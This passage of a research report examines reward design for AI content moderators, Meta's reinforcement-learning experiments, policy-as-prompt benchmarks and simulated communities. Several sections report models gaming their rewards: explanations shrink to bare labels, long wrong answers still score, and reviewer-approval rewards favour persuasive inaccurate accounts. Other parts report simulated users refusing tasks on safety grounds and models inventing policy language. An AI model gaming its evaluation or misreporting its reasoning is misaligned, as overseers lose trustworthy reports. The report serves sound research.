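A cap has a similar weakness. If the moderator is limited to five bans a week, it bans the troublemakers in the first week and then bans ordinary members until none are left after the twentieth. A total limit of five works only because the designers already know how many troublemakers there are. With a limit of ten, the moderator would use the other five bans on ordinary members. If the cap covers only permanent bans, the moderator can also suspend the same people for 30 days repeatedly.

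Human approval may not protect ordinary members if the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes and the moderator can propose the same ban repeatedly. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of the bans proposed against ordinary members, and the moderator proposes the same ban every week. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the member has a 0.95⁵² chance, or about 7%, of avoiding a ban for a year. A platform can prevent this by requiring new evidence before a second proposal. It should also avoid rewarding the moderator for approvals, because training would then favour accounts that persuade the reviewer, even if they are inaccurate.

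None of these repairs helps when the moderator is rewarded for removals. That moderator has no incentive to ban anyone, so it never incurs the penalty, reaches the cap or sends a ban to the reviewer. The problem is that its reward places no value on sparing members the violations in the first place.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under five assumptions including limited resources and limited evaluation, an optimised AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. The proof builds on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model of workers with several tasks. If an employer pays for only the tasks that are easy to measure, workers neglect the others.

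### Training a classifier at Meta

Most reinforcement learning in moderation trains a system to judge one item at a time rather than to run a community, and the reward depends on whether the judgement was right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods used with language models, describes three sources of reward: a separate model trained on human preferences, a rule that software can check (a "verifiable" reward), or another language model acting as judge.

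*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Meta, December 2025) describes training small open Qwen models on three tasks drawn from Meta's production data. In each task, the model explained its reasoning before giving a label. The researchers first tried verifiable rewards alone, then combined them with a judge.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. For each item the model writes *N* answers, which receive rewards R₁ to R_N. The advantage of answer *i* is

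A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model answers eight times, and two answers have the correct label and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely, with a limit on how far each update can move the model. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the item teaches the model nothing.

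Many developers also add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Meta's researchers set that penalty to zero because their models performed better without it.

#### Correct labels, poor explanations

When the researchers rewarded only the correct label, performance soon stopped improving and the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many were nearly empty, with just "true" or "false" after them. A measure of factual errors also improved, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims that could be wrong. So the reward and one of the measures meant to check it were both misleading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the usual pattern in large models, which seldom fail outright but learn to look good under evaluation.

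The results also depended on whether models had first learned to copy labelled examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Models that went straight into reinforcement learning became worse at following instructions and sometimes went off topic. The fine-tuned models kept a tidy structure but made more factual errors, and their plausible arguments for the expected label did not always match the policy or the item. If a platform shows such an explanation during an appeal, the user or human reviewer may argue about a reason that had little to do with the decision.

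The scores had a problem too. By the time the model writes its label, its reasoning has usually settled the matter, so the probability of the label is close to 0 or 1 even when the case is doubtful. A threshold then has few intermediate scores to separate. One remedy is to let the model reason several times and average the results:

P(*y* | *q*) = E_r[P(*y* | *r*, *q*)],

where *q* is the input, *r* is one line of reasoning and E_r is the average over many of them. If five attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.99, the average is 0.79, and a platform could send the item to a person. On one task this raised recall by about 5 percentage points when the threshold was set for 90% precision. Sampling a single answer at random, without any averaging, had already gained 3 of those points, and more than four attempts brought no consistent improvement.

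Asking the model to reconsider helped far more. The model gives a first decision, answers smaller factual questions (such as whether the item contains a link) and then gives a final label. On another task, recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%.

#### A reward in four parts

To improve the explanations, the researchers combined four rewards with equal weights:

R_total = ¼ R_label + ¼ R_format + ¼ R_length + ¼ R_rubric.

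The first part of the reward checks the label, the second checks that the answer has the required structure, and the third favours explanations within a chosen range of lengths. In the fourth, a language model or a person grades the reasoning against a list of questions. In a task that compares two profiles, for example, the judge checks whether the reasoning includes a correct comparison of the two profile pictures.

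The next table gives F1 scores for one task, with confidence intervals in brackets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Parts of the reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

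Both models did best with all four parts, but the intervals overlap and the true gain could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. The length reward made no difference to one model. Even the best versions had a precision of 54%, which might be good enough to choose items for human review but is far too low for automatic bans.

The combined reward can also be hacked. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a long, well-formatted answer with the wrong label and worthless reasoning earns 0.5, while a bare correct label earns 0.25. The reward's reliability then depends on the judge detecting bad reasoning and on the model being unable to learn what the judge misses.

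#### Fewer labels

The clearest benefit of reinforcement learning was that it needed less data. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Meta's policy staff label the first few hundred examples themselves, and expanding those to a few thousand reliable labels usually takes several months. A platform that needs only the first few hundred could adapt a trained model to a new rule much sooner.

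Careful selection further reduced the number of examples needed. The researchers asked a model to judge each of 677 examples six times and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. A likely reason, given the formula for the advantage, is that an example the model always gets right or always gets wrong produces no difference in reward to learn from.

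The same Qwen3 model that reached that F1 of 0.88 scored only 0.61 on the same task in the comparison of rewards, so the two experiments must have differed in other ways. Such differences can matter more than the reward. On this task, raising the number of answers used for each update from 128 to 2,048 increased recall at 90% precision from 18% to 85%.

Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the models more consistent rather than more knowledgeable. Before it, they could often produce the right answer in one of several attempts, and afterwards they produced it more reliably. On one task, the share of correct single attempts rose from 72% to 82%.

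#### Agreement with experts

These figures all measure how well a model agrees with expert labels, not community health. The model gets no feedback about what happens after its decision, such as whether the author leaves or other members feel safer.

A moderation system can ruin a community even if its classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose the invented community has such a classifier, and a separate rule permanently bans members at their first violation. Ordinary members commit an average of 5.2 violations a year. If these occur at random, the chance that a given member commits none in a year is e^(−5.2), so fewer than 1% of ordinary members would remain after a year.

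### Rewarding the state of a community

The best evidence on rewards for group outcomes comes from outside content moderation. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for a four-player game. In each round, the planner hands out money from a common pool, and players can keep their share or return some of it. Returned money grows by 40%. The planner's reward was the total that players kept over the whole game, so its reward was lower if the pool ran out.

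The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played several hundred games. They then trained the planner on these simulated players and tested it and simpler rules on new groups of people. One rule shared money in proportion to past contributions, so someone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never contribute again, which worked like a permanent ban. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none did so with all four players still active.

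The trained planner also often excluded people who kept too much, but it soon let them back in. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. Sixty-five percent of the planner's games lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players. Brief exclusion raised the planner's reward because that reward counted everyone's earnings, including the excluded player's. The result supports short suspensions in general, but each contribution in this game was a single number that nobody could dispute, while moderators often disagree about whether a post breaks a rule.

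*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) studies moderation on a simulated platform with 10,000 users. The moderator can warn a user, demote a post, remove it, ban its author or take no action. Its goal is to cut harmful content while keeping activity and engagement at the levels they would have without moderation. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps between these three measures and their targets, plus a penalty for actions out of proportion to the post. The table shows the average loss in normal conditions and during a temporary surge of harmful posting (lower is better).

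| Moderator | Normal conditions | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Removes every post above a fixed harm score | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Adjusts the removal threshold to the platform's overall level of harm | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Matches the action to the severity of each post | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predicts the later effects of each action | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| Responds to present, past and changing gaps from the targets | 0.065 | 0.661 |

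In normal conditions, removing every post above a fixed score was worse than doing nothing, because it met the target for harm but reduced activity and engagement. A moderator that matched its action to the post did better, but it banned users who wrote the most harmful posts. It banned many more during the surge, and the bans remained after the surge passed. The two moderators that accounted for all three goals relied on milder actions. In normal conditions, one never banned anybody, and the other did so only briefly at the start.

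The penalty for disproportionate actions works much like a penalty on every ban. A ban counts as proportionate if the post has a harm score of 0.8 or more, and below that the penalty is the square of the shortfall. Banning someone over a post scored at 0.7 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, while a score of 0.3 adds 0.25. A moderator will still impose a disproportionate ban if doing so raises the rest of its reward by more than the penalty.

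The simulation's assumptions also favour mild actions. Each warning makes a user 10% less harmful on average, and the effects of repeated warnings add up and never wear off. Tessa and colleagues took the sizes of such effects from earlier studies of real platforms, but the simulation also assumes that moderators know the average effects in advance and that users don't influence one another. The moderators are controllers that use formulas the researchers designed, and the paper mentions reinforcement learning only as an alternative. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) likewise lists training for long-term community health as future work.

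*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025) uses a language model to play community members who write actual posts and replies. The researchers gave each member a personality and a demographic profile, then ran every conversation with and without moderation. The strictest rule, which banned members at their second toxic post, cut total toxicity by about half but also removed 45% of all content, much of it harmless. Banning members at their ninth toxic post removed 4% of content and reduced toxicity by about 6%. Warnings written for each member reduced toxicity by about 8% on average without removing any content, though they had no effect in one of the five runs. If the reward were based on lower toxicity alone, the strictest ban would score far higher than the other two approaches, for the same reason that banning everyone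 scores highest in the invented community.

### Simulated members and real people

A platform can try a harsh rule in a simulation without hurting anyone, but the simulation is useful only if its members react to moderation as people would. Koster and colleagues had good evidence that the simulated players in their game reacted as people would. The players had learned from people playing the same game, and their results closely matched those of new human groups.

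There is weaker evidence that language models playing social media users behave like real people. In the simulation by Fidone and colleagues, less agreeable members were more toxic, as they are on Reddit, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was considerably stronger (−0.32, against −0.18 in the real data). About 7% of the simulated posts were repetitive nonsense. The researchers did not compare the simulated members' reactions to warnings with those of real people, though that comparison matters most for choosing a penalty.

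*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that models trained to be helpful and harmless often drift towards consensus when they play social media users. This makes moderation hard to study in simulation, because a community of polite members needs little of it. Fidone and colleagues avoided this problem by using an uncensored model.

Huang (2026) ran into the same problem in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, which simulated the spread of three hateful posts and one harmless post that had all been widely shared on Bluesky. When asked to play a user and decide whether to share a post, the model often refused on safety grounds. The hateful posts barely spread (0–5% amplification), while the harmless one reached 92%. Huang then asked the model to predict how likely the user was to share the post, which reduced the refusals.

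The revised simulation captured some features of the real spread better than simple rules did, and others worse. A more basic limit was that posts could travel only between users who followed one another. Even if every simulated user had shared everything they saw, the spread of hateful posts would have reached only 8–24% of its real size. Huang's explanation is that most of the real spread came through Bluesky's algorithmic feeds. A penalty that worked well in this simulation would therefore have been tested on only a small part of the real spread.

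Even trivial changes to the instructions can change how a simulated person behaves. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They presented the same description of a player as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing the format shifted one leading model's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, and another's by only one point. If the simulated members of a forum were equally sensitive, the layout of their profiles could determine which penalty appeared to work. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about moderation policy need the strictest robustness checks.

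Researchers can also compare a simulated community with a real one. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with data from Voat, a former rival to Reddit, on activity, reply networks and toxicity. This test is worthwhile, but a simulation could reproduce an ordinary week and still be wrong about what people do after a ban. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of such simulations, found that researchers had not adequately addressed validation.

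Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, propose a clearer way to state the results. In their invented example, a bot replies to the first uncivil message in a simulated conversation, and the share of conversations that turn into severe harassment is 30% without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never makes a conversation worse, it would have prevented 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 73%, of the severe harassment that occurred without it. But only 1 − 0.70/0.92, or 24%, of the conversations that avoided severe harassment with the bot needed it to do so. The first figure would interest a moderator investigating an incident, and the second would interest a company deciding whether to use the bot everywhere. Both figures apply to a real community only if the simulation matches its rates of harassment.

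Simulated members may also fail to police one another. *Form Without Function* (2026) found almost no downvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and no sign that the agents enforced community norms. This is only indirect evidence, because Moltbook's agents are not trying to imitate people. But a simulation whose members did not police one another would exaggerate the need for an automated moderator, since members of human communities do some of the moderating themselves.

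Training a moderator in a simulation makes these errors more serious, since training can find strategies that succeed only because of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulation exploitable if one strategy scores higher than another in the simulation but lower in the real world, which is similar to how Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking. Suppose that in a simulation of the invented community, banned members never come back. Banning the troublemakers is then worth 855 in the simulation, and banning nobody is worth 685. If each banned troublemaker in fact returns at once under a new name and posts 10 violations a week and nothing good, the true value of the bans is 950 − 10 × 59.5, or 355.

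The paper proves that such reversals are practically unavoidable when a system can choose from a large enough range of strategies. It also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size. A less accurate simulation has a shorter safe horizon, so it is least reliable for judging permanent bans, whose effects last for years.

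## Laboratory tests of models that apply written rules

Laboratory tests need only a written policy and a set of posts that people have already labelled, not simulated members. The results depend on how the policy is worded, so this section starts with how to write one.

### Writing a policy for a machine

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable language models that classify text under a policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted posts, and four to six short examples covering both. It advises operators to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to send ambiguous cases to human review. The policy must also specify the exact form of the answer, such as a single digit, or a label with the number of the rule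 the post breaks.

Rules also affect one another. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they do so in the policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. An exception overrides a prohibition, as when a platform bans images of violence but allows them in posts that condemn it. A condition limits when a prohibition applies, for instance only to posts that celebrate the violence. Some rules soften the response from removal to a warning label, and others apply side by side. Experienced human moderators often know which rule takes precedence, but a model has no reliable way to determine this unless the rules' author has written the order down.

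Real policies are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. OpenAI's early tests suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), though it can handle about 10,000.

Lengthening a policy seems to help only when it adds information. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. The model became more accurate on average as the researchers added facts and examples to the policy, but it did worst with a wordier version of the same policy. It was right about 79% of the time with both a version that had altered punctuation and a more concise version, but it made different mistakes with each, so choosing between them would change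 some moderation decisions. *The Gray Area* (2026), which tried 11 prompts on Reddit comments, reports that larger models are less sensitive to such changes.

Operators can start from ready-made or automatically drafted policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces ready-made policies on risks to teenagers. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a policy by itself. In several subject areas, its drafts worked about as well as sections written by experts. Such starting points should save more effort on common harms than on the customs of a single community.

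### One rule, from two words to eight clauses

Suppose the chess club's group has the rule "No self-promotion". Its moderators wrote it after a coach filled the group with adverts for lessons, and everyone agrees that those adverts should be removed. But members also announce free tournaments, link to game analysis on their own blogs and recommend books they have written. A model given only those two words can't tell which of these posts the club objects to.

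The left-hand column of the table, read downwards, is a fuller policy.

| Addition | What it fixes | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-promotion is a post that directs readers to something from which its author earns money or gains followers. | Free tournaments are allowed. | Analysis on a member's own blog now counts, because it may win followers. |
| 2. Treat a link as the author's own only if the post says so, or if the account's name or profile matches it. | The model no longer guesses who owns a website. | The coach can advertise from an anonymous second account. |
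| 3. Allow it if the author is answering a member's request and says that the work is their own. | An author can mention their book when someone asks for one. | The coach can get a friend to ask for lessons. |
| 4. Allow it if the post contains a complete analysis that readers can follow without the link. | The blogger can share games. | Someone has to judge what "complete" means. |
| 5. Clauses 3 and 4 cover one post per author in any seven days. | Nobody can use the exceptions daily. | The moderator needs each author's posting history. |
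| 6. The ban on gambling links overrides clauses 3 and 4. | A casino's paid partner can't answer a request for places to play. | Whoever adds a rule later has to decide where it ranks. |
| 7. Allowed: a fully annotated game with a link to the author's blog. Violation: one move and "see the rest on my channel". | The model has a guide to "complete". | It may conclude that blogs are fine and video channels are not. |
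| 8. Answer ALLOWED, VIOLATION or REVIEW, with the number of the deciding clause. Answer REVIEW if information that a clause requires is missing. | Unclear cases reach a person, and the clause numbers help moderators find the parts that cause trouble. | If the model answers REVIEW too often, the volunteers save little time. If it rarely does, it is guessing. |

The club can test this draft by having two moderators apply it separately to 50 old posts. Where they disagree, the wording needs work before errors are attributed to the model. Clauses 2, 3 and 5 also depend on information outside the post (the profile, the earlier request and the posting history), which the surrounding software must supply. Ordinary code should handle clause 5 because code counts reliably.

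### From GPT-3.5 to current models

*LLM-Mod* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 744 posts and the rules of nine subreddits (Reddit communities). The model left 92.3% of the permitted posts alone but caught only 43.1% of the violations. It spotted a forbidden hypothetical question about Alexander the Great that contained obvious clues, but missed a post in a debating community that argued about a friend's opinion, although the rules required posters to argue about their own. Asking the model to first explain the rules and define their terms did not consistently improve its performance.

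The test had weaknesses. The researchers or ChatGPT wrote 108 of the 144 violations, and only two of the nine subreddits supplied both permitted and forbidden posts. *Watch Your Language* (2024) used real comments and compared GPT-3.5's decisions with those of human moderators. In the median subreddit, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 64% and its precision was 83%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested much newer models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky. They chose 1,000 posts at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 similar posts without such a label, and 1,000 from organisations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

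The models received either instructions or examples. The fullest instructions contained Bluesky's definitions of its labels, the principles behind them and detailed rules for applying them. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. Models given examples saw the definitions, ten earlier decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The table gives results for the random posts, using the most typical examples of each label.

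| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

For the best model, the two methods were almost equal. Using examples cost far more because each query had to include dozens of old posts and their images. Gemma 4, which operators can run on their own machines, was about 6.5 times slower with examples. Choosing the old posts most similar to the new one as examples made the models flag too many posts, especially as "rude".

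The detailed rules were the most helpful part of the instructions, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. With only a short list of forbidden categories, models seem to flag too many posts.

Gemini's F1 score is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but which one is better depends on the penalty for each kind of error. The figures are consistent with 24 violations among the random posts, of which Gemini found 16 and Bluesky's system found three. Gemini also wrongly flagged 13 other posts, while Bluesky's system made no wrong flags. With the penalties used in the earlier calculations, 4 for a missed violation and 1 for a wrongful removal, Gemini's total penalty is 45 and Bluesky's is 84. If every flag led to a permanent ban and the penalty for each wrongful ban were 50, Gemini's total would rise to 682 and Bluesky's would stay at 84.

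The comparison is also a little unfair to Bluesky, because it automates labels for sexual content, gore and self-harm but leaves threats, intolerance and rudeness to its staff. Still, people judged 34.6% of the lookalike posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled to be violations, and the four main models caught 84–88% of these when given full instructions.

GPT-3.5 would have done much worse at the same base rate. With the error rates from *LLM-Mod*, it would correctly flag about 12 of every 1,000 posts and wrongly flag about 75. The two tests used different posts and rules, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress.

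Models built for safety did not do better. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to screen conversations with chatbots, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts using its own categories and 0.24 using Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from scored 0.44. Training on one fixed list of harms seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse at following another.

*CaseLaw* (2026) takes the use of precedents further by judging each new post through a vote among the labels of similar stored cases. An operator can therefore change the policy by relabelling cases. On its own benchmark of posts about antagonism between men and women, the system reached precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1%. Moderators may find it easier to relabel a case than to word a general rule, but someone has to keep the old decisions consistent.

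### Several policies at once

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow policies it hasn't seen, partly to avoid Llama Guard's problem. In one internal test, OpenAI gave models several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

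The measure behind those low scores is harsh. If there were ten policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3% overall. On an older public set of moderation examples, both versions had an F1 of 82.9%.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) lists two limits of the model. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and reading a policy for every post takes time and computing power. For some risks, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then has its internal version of the model examine only that content, so the model never examines anything the classifiers miss.

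### Exceptions and missing context

A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by removing every bloody image on a platform where most bloody images break the rules. Lu and colleagues tried to detect this by testing the steps that lead to a verdict. They broke platform policies into 93 small rules with 92 relations between them, then assembled 2,166 combinations of image and text about nudity, dangerous behaviour and injury, and used them to test ten models. The table compares the best model on each task with the average of two human experts.

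| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules that apply to a case | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how rules affect one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide after receiving the missing context | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly in every context for the same case | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first four rows give the average F1 score across the possible answers, and the last gives the percentage of cases. In the last two tasks, the researchers kept the image and text the same but changed the audience (general or children) or the purpose (such as medical or educational). A model that ignored these changes could still get many individual verdicts right, which helps explain why the last score is so much lower.

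The second task is the least like real moderation, because models must name the relation between two rules without seeing a case. Someone can apply an exception correctly and still struggle to classify it. The results in the last two rows are more worrying for a platform, because users can't rely on an exception for medical images if the moderator applies it only some of the time.

Leading models seem unreliable at judging whether they have enough information to decide a case, both when information is missing and when it is sufficient. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models tend to force a decision when information is missing. On cases where even the text and image together were not enough, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4%. But a model that always forced a decision would have done well on cases where the text and the image were each sufficient, and there the two models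 scored only 16.2% and 8.2%. Giving the models an explicit list of the rules and relations changed their scores on this task by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. A REVIEW option like the one in clause 8 therefore needs its own test.

### Languages, dialects and targeted groups

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in 13 language settings from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. It consists of requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers, so it is only indirect evidence about community posts. Language models wrote the items directly in each language, following local rules, instead of translating them from English. Some requests stated their intentions plainly, and others hid the same intentions in professional or bureaucratic language.

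The largest version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model with fixed categories, had an F1 of 0.61 on the plain requests and 0.08 on the disguised ones. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.85 and 0.84, a strong result for written rules, but the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each item. A platform's system would have to find the right rule first. The gpt-oss-safeguard model's score fell to 0.61 on chatbots' answers, which were borderline by design. Zhao and colleagues' own larger model scored higher on all three sets (0.97, 0.90 and 0.66), but they had trained it on requests produced in the same way.

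These scores combine all the languages, so they don't show which ones a model handles badly. Even separate scores would be hard to compare, because each language has its own rules and items. A fair comparison would need equally difficult posts in every language, but translation tends to lose the local expressions that make moderation hard.

The clearest evidence about particular groups comes from older systems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows each service's false positive rate and the share of hateful texts it missed, for a set of long comments with explicit hate and a set that relies more on stereotypes and hints.

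| Service | Explicit: false positives | Explicit: missed | Implicit: false positives | Implicit: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

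All five services missed more hate when it was implicit, and they relied heavily on the names of groups. On 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385. The researchers confirmed this reliance by swapping group names in otherwise identical neutral sentences and by estimating how much each word contributed to a score. Words such as "black" raised the score by themselves. The services therefore tended to flag people who were discussing their own identity, reclaiming a slur or arguing against hate speech.

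Better thresholds would have prevented some of these errors. On one set of partly machine-written texts, OpenAI's service gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one 87% of the time, but only 70% of its verdicts were correct. When the harmless text scored higher, no threshold could have classified both correctly.

Dialect causes a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers associated features of African American English with hate speech. They also cite studies that often found worse performance in languages other than English. An operator using a language model can now write "reclaimed slurs are allowed" into the policy. Majumdar and colleagues didn't examine whether their models treat different groups equally, so their results don't show how much such a rule helps.

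### The dispute over policy-as-prompt

Palla and colleagues see the main advantage of policy-as-prompt as letting operators revise a rule quickly. OpenAI adds that the model can give reasons for its verdict, which moderators can inspect. A user who knows which clause decided the case can also write a better appeal.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Anna Neumann and three co-authors argue that prompts are too unreliable for moderation. They also object to the effect on communities. Volunteers work out what their rules mean by discussing difficult cases and hearing appeals, so if a model takes over these decisions, the volunteers lose the knowledge they would need to revise the rules. They may also start to word the rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that nobody can exploit it. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model should only assist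 people, because it can't take responsibility for a decision.

Palla and colleagues share some of these worries. They fear that platforms will start to prefer rules that models handle well, and compare this to the American Television Code of the 1950s, which pushed local stations towards the same mainstream standards. The chess club's limit of one post in seven days carries a little of that risk. The limit is easy to check, but adverts annoyed the members, not frequent posting in itself.

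The laboratory results support the technical objection. Even the best model in Majumdar and colleagues' test flagged nearly as many random posts wrongly as correctly. Posts can also contain text designed to manipulate the model. People make mistakes too, but the experts in *RuleSafe-VL* were far more reliable than any model when the context changed.

The evidence on fast revision is mixed. Adding Bluesky's detailed rules changed the models' behaviour a great deal, so the text of a policy matters. But *GMP* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they struggled when new rules contradicted judgements they had learned in training. A platform that bans one more kind of scam can probably just edit the prompt, but a community with unusual customs, such as friendly insults, may find that the model keeps applying the ordinary standard. Both would need to test the new wording before using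 it, which takes up some of the time saved.

The reasons models give can mislead, as in Meta's training experiments. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including policy language the operator never supplied. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules when justifying its verdicts, though the other half may seldom matter. A person can at least check whether a cited clause fits the post.

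No laboratory test can measure whether volunteers lose their expertise, since that would take years and a real community. The point about responsibility is a matter of principle, and Neumann and colleagues probably take it too far. The people who install a model can answer for its decisions, as they already do for a keyword filter. That seems enough for hiding a post until someone hears an appeal, but a person should make the decision to ban someone permanently.

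### Threads, changing norms and disputed labels

Majumdar and colleagues judged each post by itself, but a reply such as "you would say that" can be a joke between friends or part of a harassment campaign, and only the earlier messages show which. They also didn't follow links, so a harmless sentence linking to a forbidden page counted as harmless.

Communities also keep changing their rules after a benchmark's labels are fixed. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traces subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023. These range from precise bans on posting personal information to "don't be a dick". Much of what moderators enforce isn't written down, and *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tries to infer these unwritten criteria from moderation decisions in 97 subreddits. A model that followed the published rules perfectly would still contradict some of those decisions.

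A comment can follow a community's rules and still not fit in. *VASTU* (2026) tested whether models could recognise the comments that a subreddit values, as measured by votes, and the models struggled. The task left out the hardest cases, since it compared comments in the top 5% with those in the bottom 70%.

Finally, benchmarks over-represent cases on which the labellers agree. Zhao and colleagues used five language models to label their items and discarded any item on which fewer than four agreed. People who later labelled a sample of the remaining items agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues kept disputed posts but used labels from researchers rather than experienced moderators.

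Two of the researchers also independently chose the better verdict on posts where Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, had given different ones. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One post was an obscene insult aimed at both Christ and the reader, which Gemma classified as intolerance and Qwen as rudeness. One researcher accepted both answers, and the other preferred Gemma's.

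## Experiments on live communities

Someone whose comment is removed may behave better, carry on as before or leave. To find out which, researchers have to compare people who received a penalty, a warning or a reward with similar people who didn't.

A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance. If a forum displays its rules above 1,000 randomly chosen discussions and not above 1,000 others, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so a large difference in behaviour probably comes from the rules. Trials of post removal are rare because the platform would have to leave abuse up for the comparison group. Malicious users could also exploit a system that randomly exempted some posts from removal, as Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) note in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*.

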